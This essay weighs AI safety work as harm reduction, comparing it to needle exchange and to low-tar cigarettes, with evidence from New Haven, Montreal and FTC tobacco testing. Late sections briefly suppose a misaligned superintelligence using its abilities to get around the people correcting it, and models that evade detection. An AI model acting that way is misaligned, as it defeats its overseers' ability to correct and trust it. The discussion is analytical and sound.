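# Harm reduction and prohibition in public health as an analogy for AI safety work

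## What harm reduction is, and why AI safety work is compared to it

Harm reduction is a public health approach that lowers the damage an activity does while accepting that the activity may continue. The standard example is the needle exchange, where people who inject heroin swap used needles for sterile ones. They keep injecting, but they are less likely to catch HIV. The idea developed in drug policy, and public health researchers have since applied it to smoking, drinking, teenage sex and driving. Recently it has entered arguments about artificial intelligence, among people who think the companies building the most advanced AI are acting recklessly but don't expect anyone to stop them. These people have to decide whether to help make the AI somewhat safer or stay out of the work.

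Harm reduction has two older alternatives, prohibition and abstinence-only policy, which people often confuse. Prohibition is a legal ban on an activity or product, backed by enforcement. Abstinence-only policy uses teaching or funding to urge people not to engage in an activity, and withholds help in doing it more safely. Either policy can exist without the other. A school that tells teenagers to wait until marriage and leaves condoms out of the lesson bans nothing, and a state can outlaw heroin while paying for clean needles.

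The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter in an American study of supposedly safer tobacco products, defines a harm reduction policy as one that explicitly assumes the unwanted behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total harm to users and everyone else. That total includes disease, addiction, crime, the cost of enforcement to taxpayers and the intrusiveness of the state. Because the definition describes an aim, a policy can count as harm reduction and still leave people worse off. Theory alone also can't show which policy will reduce total harm the most, and the Institute allows that it might be one aimed purely at abstinence.

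### Origins in the AIDS years

Drug users started much of the harm reduction movement. According to *Harm Reduction* (Marlatt, 1996), users in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, or Junkie League, in 1980 as a kind of trade union, and pressed officials about housing, methadone and free sterile syringes. Their input led to the first needle exchange in Amsterdam in 1984. The city's health service delivered disposable needles in bulk each week, and the Junkiebond handed them out and collected the used ones. As AIDS spread, the number of needles and syringes exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988. Liverpool, in a part of England where doctors still prescribed heroin to some addicts, hosted the first international conference on harm reduction in 1990.

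The United States was slower to adopt harm reduction. American policy aimed to reduce the number of people using drugs at all, which RAND's *The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997) calls prevalence reduction. In 1995 California still banned needle exchange, and the director of a programme in Santa Cruz told a conference that the programme's services were totally illegal. Opponents worried that giving needles to heroin users would suggest that the government considered heroin acceptable. Supporters answered that they had not given up on abstinence. In Marlatt's account, it remains the ideal outcome, but people don't have to promise it to get help.

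### The total-harm formula

Two drug policy researchers, Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, put the logic into a formula, which the Institute of Medicine gives as follows:

Total harm = harmfulness (per use) × intensity (per user) × prevalence (of use)

In a hypothetical town, a thousand people each inject drugs 500 times a year, and each injection carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection, which makes 50 infections a year. If a needle exchange cuts the risk to 1 in 25,000 and the number of injections stays the same, infections fall to 20 a year.

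Now suppose the critics are partly right, and the exchange makes injecting seem more acceptable. The number of users rises by a fifth and each user injects a tenth more often. Infections come to about 26, still close to half of what they were. But if the needles had cut the risk per injection by only a tenth, the same change in behaviour would have raised infections to 59. So even if the critics are right about the behaviour, whether they are right about the policy depends on how much the needles reduce the risk per injection.

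The example also shows that the three factors affect one another. According to the Institute of Medicine, lower harmfulness can raise prevalence because more people start, fewer quit, and more of those who quit start again. Intensity can also rise. Much of this depends on how dangerous people think a product is, which information can change even when the actual danger stays the same. A product that only seems safer could therefore cause all of the extra use with none of the benefit. Enforcement also affects harmfulness, since users who cannot legally carry clean needles are more likely to share dirty ones. The Institute treats the size of any such effect as an empirical question and warns that findings for one product or population may not apply to another.

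### The alignment pessimist's choice

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* uses chess to explain why this is difficult. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may soon be in the same position when they check an AI's work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Safety work is technical work meant to make AI systems less dangerous, and people do it both inside and outside these companies.

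An alignment pessimist expects that nobody will solve alignment before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The forum essay *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a fairly mild case, guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and not on track to finish in time. It calls for more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying some extra time. Others put delay first. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which compares AI safety's closeness to AI developers with an imagined alliance of environmentalists and oil companies, reports that many people in AI safety see holding back superintelligent AI as the best chance there is.

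Many pessimists want an enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI. Those who cannot get one still have to decide whether to do safety work in the meantime. That work might lower the danger somewhat, but it might also make developers look more responsible than they are or help them go faster. Refusing to take part avoids complicity and leaves more time to campaign for a halt, but if development continues anyway, the systems may be more dangerous without the work. Pessimists need an analogy more than optimists do, because optimists can describe safety work as solving the problem. Pessimists expect the problem to remain unsolved, so they need some other reason to think the work is worth doing.

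### Clean needles or safer cigarettes

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, gives such a reason, using an example from Philadelphia. In the early 1990s, people around Kensington and Allegheny, an intersection with a decades-old drug market, were getting AIDS from shared needles. The local chapter of ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, handed out clean needles, and this effort grew into a nonprofit called Prevention Point. Needles counted as illegal drug paraphernalia, so the Drug Enforcement Administration pursued the group. After many arrests and a legal battle, the city obtained an exemption, which still stands.

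The post's author works on AI security but disapproves of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. This combination puzzles the author's friends and family, and sometimes the author too. Using Prevention Point as a model, the author reasons that the companies will pursue recursive self-improvement regardless, so it might as well be secure, and that securing it does not mean condoning it.

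Security is narrower than alignment, though, which limits how far the story applies. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* notes that frontier developers mostly use "security" to mean stopping hostile states from stealing their models and stopping people from misusing them. A sterile needle replaces the object that carries the virus, but guarding a model against thieves does nothing to stop the model itself from pursuing the wrong ends. One commenter on the Philadelphia post thinks formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified, might help with alignment as well as security.

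Another reader asked whether the companies would really keep going if nobody else helped secure their work, leaving it to be hacked and stolen. Perhaps they say they will continue regardless, and spend their own resources on moving faster, because they count on others to reduce the harm. This objection has little force against needle exchange, because people don't start using heroin to gain leverage over a public health department, whereas a company can plan around the help it expects.

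*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that safety-minded researchers at the leading companies did a great deal to speed AI up, and excused this by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The most likely "someone else", the essay argues, was often another safety-minded researcher with the same excuse. This is one insider's account, based partly on guesses about colleagues' motives, and the researcher does not claim to be confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. If the account is even roughly right, the belief that AI development would happen anyway, which the Philadelphia comparison assumes, helped make it happen.

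People who distrust AI developers' safety work compare it instead to the tobacco industry's filtered and low-tar cigarettes, which reassured smokers while doing little for their health. In the forum thread *ceselder's shortform*, ceselder makes a related comparison, asking whether AI companies would cut safety research first if investors' money ran short, much as research into tobacco and cancer would suffer if it depended on tobacco companies. One reply supposes that tobacco companies could make cigarettes harmless. It says they would want to, because some smokers would then decide not to quit, but a company short of cash would put survival first. A further reply says that even then, building a large tobacco company to fund the research would be self-serving, and that people should demand independent research. A commenter who defends the AI companies' incentives argues that alignment is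 commercially useful because customers want systems that follow instructions and do not leak their personal data. That is a fair reason to expect some safety research to survive a funding squeeze, but it is a weaker answer to the cigarette comparison, because filters were commercially useful too.

People who compare AI safety work to needle exchange want to show that a person can make an activity safer without endorsing it, and that refusing to help leads to deaths. Critics who compare it to the cigarette want to show that safety features can keep an industry in business by making it more acceptable to customers, staff or lawmakers, an effect called legitimation. For example, the essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealists. In terms of the formula, the first group expects a large fall in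 harmfulness and little increase in use, while the second expects a small fall in harmfulness and a large increase in use.

Very little published work examines the analogy itself. The case for needle exchange as a model for AI safety work rests mainly on that one short post and the replies to it. Tobacco comes up more often, but usually for another purpose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares Big Tobacco's influence on health research with technology companies' influence on AI research to make a point about money and regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts cigarette executives, who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence, with AI companies, which he argues flood the debate with talk of future dangers. Neither work discusses whether a safer AI model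 resembles a clean needle or a low-tar cigarette.

### The formula applied to AI

No published version of the total-harm formula for AI seems to exist, so the following translation is an inference from the original.

| Factor | Injecting drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Risk per injection | Danger per system |
| Intensity | Injections per user | Pace and scale of each developer's work |
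| Prevalence | Number of users | Number of developers |

Safety work tries to reduce the danger of each AI system, while a halt would target the pace of development and the number of companies doing it. As with drugs, changing one factor may change the others. A disputed example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on applying it to language models. *What just happened?* links this work to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into the field. It cites OpenAI's own finding that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with a simpler kind of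 training. How much the safety work contributed is therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that it did, since a model that does what people ask is worth more to whoever sells it.

A deeper problem with the translation is that multiplying the factors gives a running total of many separate harms. This works for infections, because preventing one is worthwhile whatever happens with the next. A town that goes from 50 infections a year to 26 has done well. But alignment pessimists mostly fear a single event, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, after which there would be no further harms to count.

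An example with invented numbers shows the difference. In it, each new frontier system carries a 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, independent of the others. If the chance per system is *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* systems is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 9.6% for ten systems and 63% for 100. Halving the chance per system lowers the figure for 100 systems to 39%, a very large gain. But if development continues, the chance reaches 92% by the 500th system, compared with 99% without the improvement. Unless the chance per system keeps falling, safety work of this kind gains time, which is valuable only if someone uses it to solve alignment or bring about a halt.

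Delay might even make the catastrophe worse. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, compares AI development to a climb in which handholds make climbing easier and safer, and so let the climber get higher. If she is bound to fall eventually, and a longer fall does more damage, the handholds have hurt her. This argument depends heavily on the fall being certain, though the paper also defends a version that does not require certainty. Drug policy has no close counterpart, because using a clean needle now does not make a later infection more severe.

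Many AI harms, such as fraud and leaks of personal data, do add up over many incidents, and the formula fits them about as well as it fits drugs. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should address all harms from AI systems, and that restricting it to catastrophes would make it less effective at reducing harm. It uses the term "harm reduction" only in the loose sense of reducing harm, without mentioning needles or tobacco. A pessimist can accept its argument and remain pessimistic, because success against frequent small harms is weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

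Irreversibility also removes the means of checking whether a policy works. Amsterdam could count infections and adjust. OpenAI hopes to proceed by similar trial and error, and is reassured by its expectation that AI progress will be continuous. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about alignment, objects that predicting a development does not make it safe. Tobacco deaths occur one by one and researchers can count them, but the Institute of Medicine still wanted regulators to consider it worse to wrongly accept a product as harm-reducing than to wrongly reject one that is. The case for that asymmetry is stronger when a mistaken acceptance cannot be corrected.

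## Needle exchange and the conditions under which it works

When someone injects a drug, a little of their blood stays in the syringe, and rinsing may not remove it. If that person has HIV, the blood can infect the next person who uses the syringe. In 1995 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, blamed some syringe sharing on laws against carrying needles and on nine states' requirement of a prescription to buy them, according to the panel's summary from the National Academies Press.

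A needle exchange most obviously helps by giving people their own sterile needles, so they borrow fewer used ones. But it can also prevent infections among people who share as much as before. Every infected person who uses a needle may leave virus in it, so a needle is more likely to carry HIV the more people have used it. An exchange replaces used needles with new ones, which shortens the time each needle circulates. Suppose each use has a 1 in 10 chance of contaminating a needle, and the virus then stays there. After ten uses, 65% of needles carry it. After three uses, only 27% do, so borrowing one is much less dangerous.

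### The New Haven needle tests

Edward Kaplan, Robert Heimer and other Yale researchers tested this idea in New Haven, Connecticut, where a legal exchange began operating from a van in November 1990. They examined the needles, whereas many studies of exchanges had relied on what drug users said about their habits.

The panel's full report, the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing HIV Transmission* (1995), describes the method. Clients used invented names. Newcomers who had no syringe got one from the van, and after that clients could swap syringes one for one, up to five per visit. Each syringe carried a code, so the researchers could tell how long it had been out and whether the same person had taken and returned it. The researchers tested a sample of the returned syringes for HIV-infected blood cells.

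Before the exchange opened, 67.5% of needles from the street tested positive, as did 91.7% of those from shooting galleries, where people gather to inject. In the first month, 63.9% of the needles that clients brought to the van tested positive. That share fell to 40.6% within three months, stayed near that level for most of 1991, and rose to 48.5% at the end of the year. The drop from the first month was therefore more than a third at its largest and about a quarter by December.

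The van's records fit the proposed mechanism. Between December 1990 and June 1992, the number of clients tripled and visits rose sixfold, so the average client was exchanging needles more often. The average time a syringe stayed in circulation fell from about seven days to between two and three.

A change in clientele might also have explained the cleaner needles, because the share of white clients was rising and they were less likely to have HIV. The researchers ruled this out with some algebra. At the start, 83% of clients were not white and 67.5% of syringes were infected. Seven months later the figures were 62% and 43%. If the exchange had no effect, the infection rates for needles from non-white clients (*n*) and white clients (*w*) would have stayed the same, and both of these equations would hold:

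0.83*n* + 0.17*w* = 0.675

0.62*n* + 0.38*w* = 0.43

The solution is *n* = 87.3% and *w* = −29.2%. The share of infected needles can't be negative, so the change in clientele can't explain the whole fall.

The team could not test the clients themselves, so Kaplan put the needle data into a mathematical model of HIV transmission. *Let the Needles Do the Talking! Evaluating the New Haven Needle Exchange* reports the model's estimate, a 33% reduction in new infections among clients. Experts who reviewed the model for the US General Accounting Office thought this was too low, because it counts only the effect of needles circulating for less time and assumes that nobody shared needles less often. Connecticut's legislature kept funding the programme, extended it to Bridgeport and Hartford, and decriminalised syringe possession.

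The Institute of Medicine's panel was more cautious about the model's 33% estimate. Up to 60% of clients dropped out, and the model could overstate the benefit if those who left were more often infected than those who stayed. A separate calculation estimated 1.63 new infections per 100 clients a year, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 7.2, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The evidence that fewer needles were contaminated is firm, and it is reasonable to infer from it that infections also fell.

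### Evidence from other places

Few injectors in Tacoma, Washington, had HIV, so researchers looked at hepatitis B and C, which the same needles can spread. About 75% of the injectors with new hepatitis infections had never used the exchange, compared with 26% of those without. The odds of infection were therefore roughly eight times as high for people who had never used it. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to visit an exchange.

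The panel thought no single study was conclusive, partly because researchers could not reasonably deny clean needles to a random group of drug users. So it looked for places where several kinds of evidence agreed, and judged that New Haven and Tacoma qualified. It concluded that well-run exchanges can prevent the spread of HIV and do not increase illegal drug use.

A later estimate from Philadelphia, where activists handed out needles before it was legal, was much larger. Researchers projected the city's earlier trend forward and predicted 15,248 injection-related HIV diagnoses between 1993 and 2002. There were 4,656, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Peer Reviewed Research About Syringe Service Programs*. HIV treatment improved greatly in the same decade, and an epidemic may slow by itself, so legal exchange probably does not account for the whole difference.

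Scott County, Indiana, had no needle exchange and normally recorded fewer than five HIV cases a year. Then people began sharing syringes to inject oxymorphone, a strong painkiller. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reported that the state had diagnosed 135 people by 21 April 2015. The governor had declared an emergency on 26 March, and a legal exchange opened within a week, but at least 80% of the eventual infections had probably happened by then. Modelling suggests that the same response in January 2013 would have prevented at least 127 infections.

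That estimate covers the whole public health response, including how quickly officials found new cases. *Implementation of syringe services programs* isolates the effect of the exchange by simulating the five years after one infected person joins the county's network of injectors. Without an exchange, an average of 176 people catch HIV. An exchange that is already running prevents 154 of those infections. The exact number depends on assumptions about who would use the exchange, but both estimates suggest that most of the benefit comes from acting before an outbreak is visible.

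Results for hepatitis C are less consistent. *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi, Reed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 28 studies for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. It also covered opioid substitution, in which doctors prescribe a drug such as methadone to replace heroin. In the table, a relative risk of 0.50 means half as many new infections as among people with less or no access to the service.

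| Service | Relative risk of hepatitis C | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid substitution | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| High needle coverage, all regions | 0.79 | 0.39 to 1.61 |
| High needle coverage, Europe | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.62 |
| High needle coverage, North America | 1.25 | 0.63 to 2.46 |
| Opioid substitution and high needle coverage | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.89 |

None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Differences in measurement may explain part of the regional difference. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks* notes that European studies tended to ask whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, while North American studies often counted visits to an exchange. Someone who visits regularly can still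 run out of needles between visits.

How well an exchange works also depends on the virus. A syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, according to *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, a study from Vietnam. Occasional sharing that would rarely transmit HIV can therefore transmit hepatitis C, so an exchange that supplies most of the needles people need may control HIV but not hepatitis C.

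### Higher infection rates in Montreal and Vancouver

Two Canadian studies published in 1997 seemed to show that needle exchange spread HIV. In Montreal, Bruneau et al. followed injectors for an average of almost 22 months. The estimated chance of catching HIV was 33% for those who used the exchange and 13% for those who didn't, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. In Vancouver, a study of about 1,000 injectors also found significantly more HIV among people who had used the exchange.

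The main reply is that the exchanges attracted people who were already at higher risk. Montreal's operated late at night in an area known for prostitution, and many clients injected cocaine, which people tend to inject more often than heroin. Anyone could buy needles at a pharmacy without a prescription, so people with steadier lives needed the exchange less. The epidemiologist David Vlahov made this argument in *What's the Point*, an article in the HIV magazine *POZ*. In the same article, Bruneau herself warned against concluding that exchanges in general cause infection.

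An earlier study that the Institute of Medicine reviewed found a similar gap, with 2.97 new infections per 100 person-years among people who had ever used an exchange and 0.51 among those who never had. That study, too, suggested that the exchange was drawing high-risk clients.

Selection can explain almost any bad result, so a claim of selection needs its own evidence. *Do needle exchange programmes increase the spread of HIV* (1999) followed 694 injectors in Vancouver who did not have HIV at the start. If the exchange were spreading the virus, it would most likely do so by introducing people who then shared needles. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that only 1 of 498 people said they had met a new sharing partner at the exchange.

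A later study, *Frequent needle exchange use and HIV incidence in Vancouver, Canada*, compared daily visitors with less frequent ones. After adjustment for other risks, the daily visitors' infection rate was 1.41 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.09. That range includes both no difference and a doubling, so the adjusted figure is weaker evidence for the exchange than the lack of new sharing partners is.

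Even if selection explains the comparison, these exchanges did not control HIV among their own clients. The Montreal exchange gave out at most 15 needles a visit, which may be too few for a heavy cocaine user. Baltimore later dropped its one-for-one rule and supplied needles as people needed them. Monthly distribution more than doubled, and new infections from injecting fell by about two a month, according to a report from a conference, *Widening Needle Distribution Cuts New HIV Cases in Baltimore* (Mascolini, 2017).

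### Overdose deaths and federal funding

A more recent challenge is that exchanges may increase overdose deaths. The economist Analisa Packham, in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022), studied US exchanges that opened during the opioid crisis and found that HIV fell but opioid deaths rose. But deaths might have risen anyway, since communities may open exchanges when their drug problems are getting worse. Comparing them with other places removes this problem only if deaths in both would otherwise have followed the same trend. It is hard to be sure of that because fentanyl, a very powerful synthetic opioid, was reaching different areas at different times.

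Quillette's *Rethinking “Harm Reduction”*, an essay critical of San Francisco's drug policy, supports needle exchange in its original form but argues that fentanyl has changed the risks. In the early 1990s, people could use heroin for decades, while AIDS was almost always fatal, so a dirty needle was often more dangerous than the drug. Now HIV is treatable and overdose is the greater danger. The essay blames San Francisco's approach for some of its overdose deaths, which rose from 103 in 2000 to 810 in 2023. The rise is weak evidence against needle exchange, since fentanyl raised deaths across the country and the essay itself praises Miami, which has both an exchange and a low overdose rate. But the point about fentanyl is sound, because a sterile needle does not make the drug any safer.

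American law has never fully reflected the panel's conclusion. Congress began restricting federal money for exchanges in 1988, and in 1995 the ban covered even those that were legal in their own states. Since 2016, exchanges in areas at risk of an outbreak have been able to use federal money for staff and other running costs, but generally not for needles.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*. It directed the health department to stop some of its drug-treatment grants from funding harm reduction that, according to the order, only facilitates illegal drug use. The agency that awards those grants then told recipients that they could still use the money to buy medicine to reverse overdoses, but not pipes or syringes. Neither document makes needle exchange illegal. Its legality still depends on state law, and exchanges can still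 use state, local or private money.

### Four conditions for success

Four features of needle exchange help explain its success against HIV.

The most important condition is that the harm can be removed without taking away what people want from the activity. Heroin has the same effect through a sterile needle as through a contaminated one, so users give up nothing by switching. Overdose cannot be separated from heroin use in this way, because the drug itself causes it.

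Researchers could also measure the result directly in used needles, which matters because a method that works in the laboratory may not work in practice. Bleach, for example, kills HIV in the laboratory, and for years outreach workers gave it to injectors to clean their equipment. But studies found no significant protection among injectors who said they used it consistently, possibly because few people cleaned their needles as thoroughly as a laboratory would.

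The provider earned nothing from more drug use. After Connecticut decriminalised syringe possession in 1992, the number of needles exchanged at New Haven's van fell by almost half. A company selling needles there would have had a reason to oppose decriminalisation, but a free public service had none.

Needle exchange did not appear to increase drug use. New York's exchange clients reported injecting 95 times in the month before they joined and 86 times in a later month. In Amsterdam, the share of drug users under 22 fell from 14% in 1983 to 3% in 1988, which is evidence against the exchange drawing young people into drug use. An unpublished Chicago study concluded that exchange made people inject more, but the panel found serious faults in its methods. Much of the evidence is self-reported, so it can't rule out a small increase.

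Total infections equal the number of injections multiplied by the infections per injection. If New Haven's exchange cut infections per injection by 33%, the number of injections would have had to rise by about half before total infections returned to their old level (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5).

### Protecting model weights and blocking biological misuse

Nobody seems to have published a test of AI safety work against these conditions, so the comparisons here are inferences. Two kinds of work look like promising candidates because both are meant to prevent a specific misuse of a model.

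Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the system without paying to train it, and can often remove its restrictions. Developers protect weights by limiting who can access them and watching for large data transfers. Protecting weights meets the separability condition well, because preventing theft leaves the model just as useful to the developer and its customers.

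The success of protecting model weights is harder to measure. A developer can hire people to attempt a theft, but a real spy may leave no trace, so a year without known thefts could mean good security or poor detection. The weights are also among the developer's most valuable property, so it has a reason to pay for security even if no pessimist helps. It would perhaps spend less than the public would want, though, because others would bear much of the damage from a theft.

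Better security could increase or reduce AI development. A government might let a secure company build something that it would forbid an insecure one to build. But each theft gives another group a powerful model, which it may then develop further. Pessimists who want a halt also have a reason to favour security, because a halt is harder to enforce once many groups have copies of the best models.

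Safeguards against biological misuse are meant to stop a model from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and use separate programs to screen questions and answers. Most customers want help with things like code or letters, and lose little when a model won't explain how to make a virus more contagious. A vaccine researcher may lose more, because the same knowledge can be used to make vaccines or pathogens. So the harm is separable from the benefit for most users, but only partly for some biologists. The safeguards also depend on protecting the model's weights, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

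Measurement is harder here than it was in New Haven. Testers can count how often they get past the safeguards, but that resembles testing bleach in a laboratory. The outcome that matters is whether fewer people carry out biological attacks, and such attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence. The provider's incentives are also mixed. A company can lose customers by refusing requests, but convincing safeguards let it sell a model it might otherwise have had to withhold.

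That makes growth in use a real possibility. If a safeguard stopped nine in ten dangerous attempts, attempts would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped only one in ten, growth of about 11% would be enough. A pessimist could reasonably work on the stronger safeguard, provided the nine-in-ten figure was measured against determined attackers using the released product and not just on the developer's own test questions.

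### Whether misalignment can be separated from superintelligence

Alignment pessimists mostly fear that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, would pursue the wrong goals. Much of its value would come from reaching goals by methods people would never have thought of, including ways around obstacles. If its goal were wrong, the same ability would help it get around the people trying to correct it. Removing the ability would make the system safe, but would also remove the reason for building it. Pessimists therefore hold that the danger cannot be separated from building the system.

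On this view, misalignment resembles overdose more than HIV. Securing model weights and blocking biological misuse would be like supplying clean needles when the drug has become the main danger. These measures would still prevent harm, as needle exchanges still prevent HIV.

An optimist can answer that this confuses a system's abilities with its goals. Many pessimists argue that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superintelligence with good goals is possible, and it could be as useful as one with bad goals. The danger could then, in principle, be separated from the usefulness, as the virus can be from the needle.

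A pessimist can accept this and still object that nobody knows how to make that separation. Manufacturers knew how to make a sterile needle long before AIDS, and the Yale team had a reliable test for HIV. AI developers reward behaviour they like and hope it reflects a goal they would also like, but they have no comparable way to give a system a chosen goal or to check afterwards which goal it has.

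The optimist's best reply is that partial progress can still be worth having. New Haven's needle exchange probably prevented many infections even though at least 40% of the returned needles carried HIV. Similarly, methods that catch some bad behaviour in today's models might prevent smaller accidents and make those models more trustworthy for use in research on aligning later models.

The strength of this reply depends on whether partial methods keep working as systems become more capable, and the hepatitis C results give reason to doubt that they will. In the North American studies, needle coverage that seemed good enough for HIV had no clear effect on hepatitis C, at least partly because hepatitis C spreads much more easily. A method that catches most of a weak model's bad behaviour may likewise fail with a model that is better at avoiding detection.

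The hepatitis C studies also found more consistent results for opioid substitution, which reduces how often people inject, than for needle exchange. The nearest equivalent in AI is slower development, and a pessimist who doubts that partial alignment methods will keep working has good reason to prioritize slowing down.

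## Low-tar cigarettes and safety tests that stop tracking the danger

The Yale researchers in New Haven tested needles that people had used, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested cigarettes with a smoking machine. Beginning in 1967, it measured how much tar and nicotine each brand produced when the machine smoked it. Tar is the particles in smoke, excluding water and nicotine, and it contains the main chemicals that cause lung cancer. Over the next three decades the average tar reading fell by almost half, but smokers who switched to low-tar brands got little or no health benefit.

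### How the machine measured tar

*Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) describes the FTC's test, in which a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had picked these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare the cigarettes of the day, which were nearly all unfiltered and similar in size.

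Most people smoke harder than the machine does. Across 32 studies, the average puff was 43 millilitres and the average gap between puffs was 34 seconds, compared with 58 seconds for the machine. A test that is wrong by the same proportion for every brand can still rank them correctly, but manufacturers changed their cigarettes in ways that lowered the machine's reading by more than they lowered what a person would inhale. Some cigarettes burned faster, so the machine took fewer puffs. Others had a longer band of paper around the filter, which made the machine stop sooner, although a person could still smoke the tobacco underneath.

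Vent holes had the largest effect. These tiny holes ring the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, and let in air that dilutes the smoke. In 32 American brands, this air made up between 0% and 83% of each puff. The testing machine left the holes open, but a smoker's lips or fingers could cover them.

The sales-weighted average tar reading fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. Cigarettes with readings between about 6.5 and 14.5 mg were called "light", and those with lower readings were called "ultralight". Hecht and colleagues (2005) point out in *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens* that these names imply the cigarettes are less harmful.

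### How smokers made up the difference

People smoke largely for the nicotine, and to get their usual amount from a low-yield cigarette they draw harder or more often, or block the vents. This is called compensatory smoking, and smokers may not notice they are doing it. Kozlowski and O'Connor (2002), in *Cigarette filter ventilation is a defective design*, blame this partly on misleading taste, since diluted smoke feels mild even in a large puff.

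A simple formula gives the extra puff volume a smoker needs to make up for the air:

Increase in puff volume (%) = dilution ÷ (100 − dilution) × 100

Dilution is the percentage of a puff that is air from the vents. At 40% dilution, a smoker needs a 58-millilitre puff, 67% larger than the machine's 35-millilitre puff, to draw as much smoke as the machine would from an unvented cigarette.

The table applies this to an invented cigarette with 40% dilution, in which every 35 millilitres of undiluted smoke carries 1.5 mg of tar.

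| Who smokes it | Puffs | Puff size | Dilution | Tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 10 | 35 ml | 40% | 9 mg |
| A person who takes larger puffs | 10 | 58 ml | 40% | 15 mg |
| A person who takes average puffs, but more of them | 14 | 43 ml | 40% | 15 mg |
| A person who covers some of the vents | 10 | 43 ml | 20% | 15 mg |

Without vents, the machine would have measured 15 mg of tar. The vents cut the reading to 9 mg, but each of the three people still takes in about 15 mg without doing anything unusual.

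Larger puffs alone can't always make up for dilution. At 83% dilution, a smoker would need an impractical 206-millilitre puff. But smokers can combine larger puffs with other methods. In two studies by the tobacco company Philip Morris, a smoker took nearly 1,400 millilitres from a Carlton, one of the most heavily ventilated brands. That was almost five times what the FTC test would predict for the whole cigarette.

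Smokers who get their usual nicotine from low-tar cigarettes also get most of their usual tar, because the two come in a fairly fixed ratio. The National Cancer Institute (2001) reviewed the evidence in Monograph 13 and found that, among people smoking brands they had chosen themselves, a brand's nicotine rating had little or no relationship to how much nicotine they absorbed. The review also found that manufacturers had designed cigarettes to score low on the testing machine but deliver more nicotine to smokers, because smokers abandoned brands that really did deliver less.

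A better machine test was possible. Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, tested 24 varieties of cigarette bought in Australia with both the old method, which takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and a Canadian method, which takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the vents blocked. Cigarettes with more ventilation gave lower tar readings under the old method, but under the Canadian one the readings were far higher and ventilation no longer predicted them. The Canadian test may overstate what some people inhale, since not everyone covers every hole, but it removes the false difference between brands.

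### Lung cancer among smokers of low-tar brands

The most direct evidence on deaths comes from Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*. They followed about 940,000 American adults, including about 225,000 smokers, from 1982 to 1988. They grouped the smokers by the tar rating of their brand in 1982 and adjusted for age, education, diet, workplace asbestos exposure and other factors. In the table, a hazard ratio of 1.44 means a lung cancer death rate 44% higher than among smokers of medium-tar brands.

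| Tar rating of brand | Men (95% confidence interval) | Women (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low, up to 7 mg | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.45) | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.21) |
| Low, 8 to 14 mg | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.16) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |
| Medium, 15 to 21 mg | 1 | 1 |
| High, 22 mg or more, no filter | 1.44 (1.20 to 1.73) | 1.64 (1.26 to 2.15) |

The intervals are consistent with a small benefit from low-tar brands, but not with anything near the halving of risk that a very low rating might suggest. Quitting made a much larger difference. Men who had quit between the ages of 35 and 54 had a death rate about 77% lower than men who still smoked medium-tar brands, and the figure for women was 74%.

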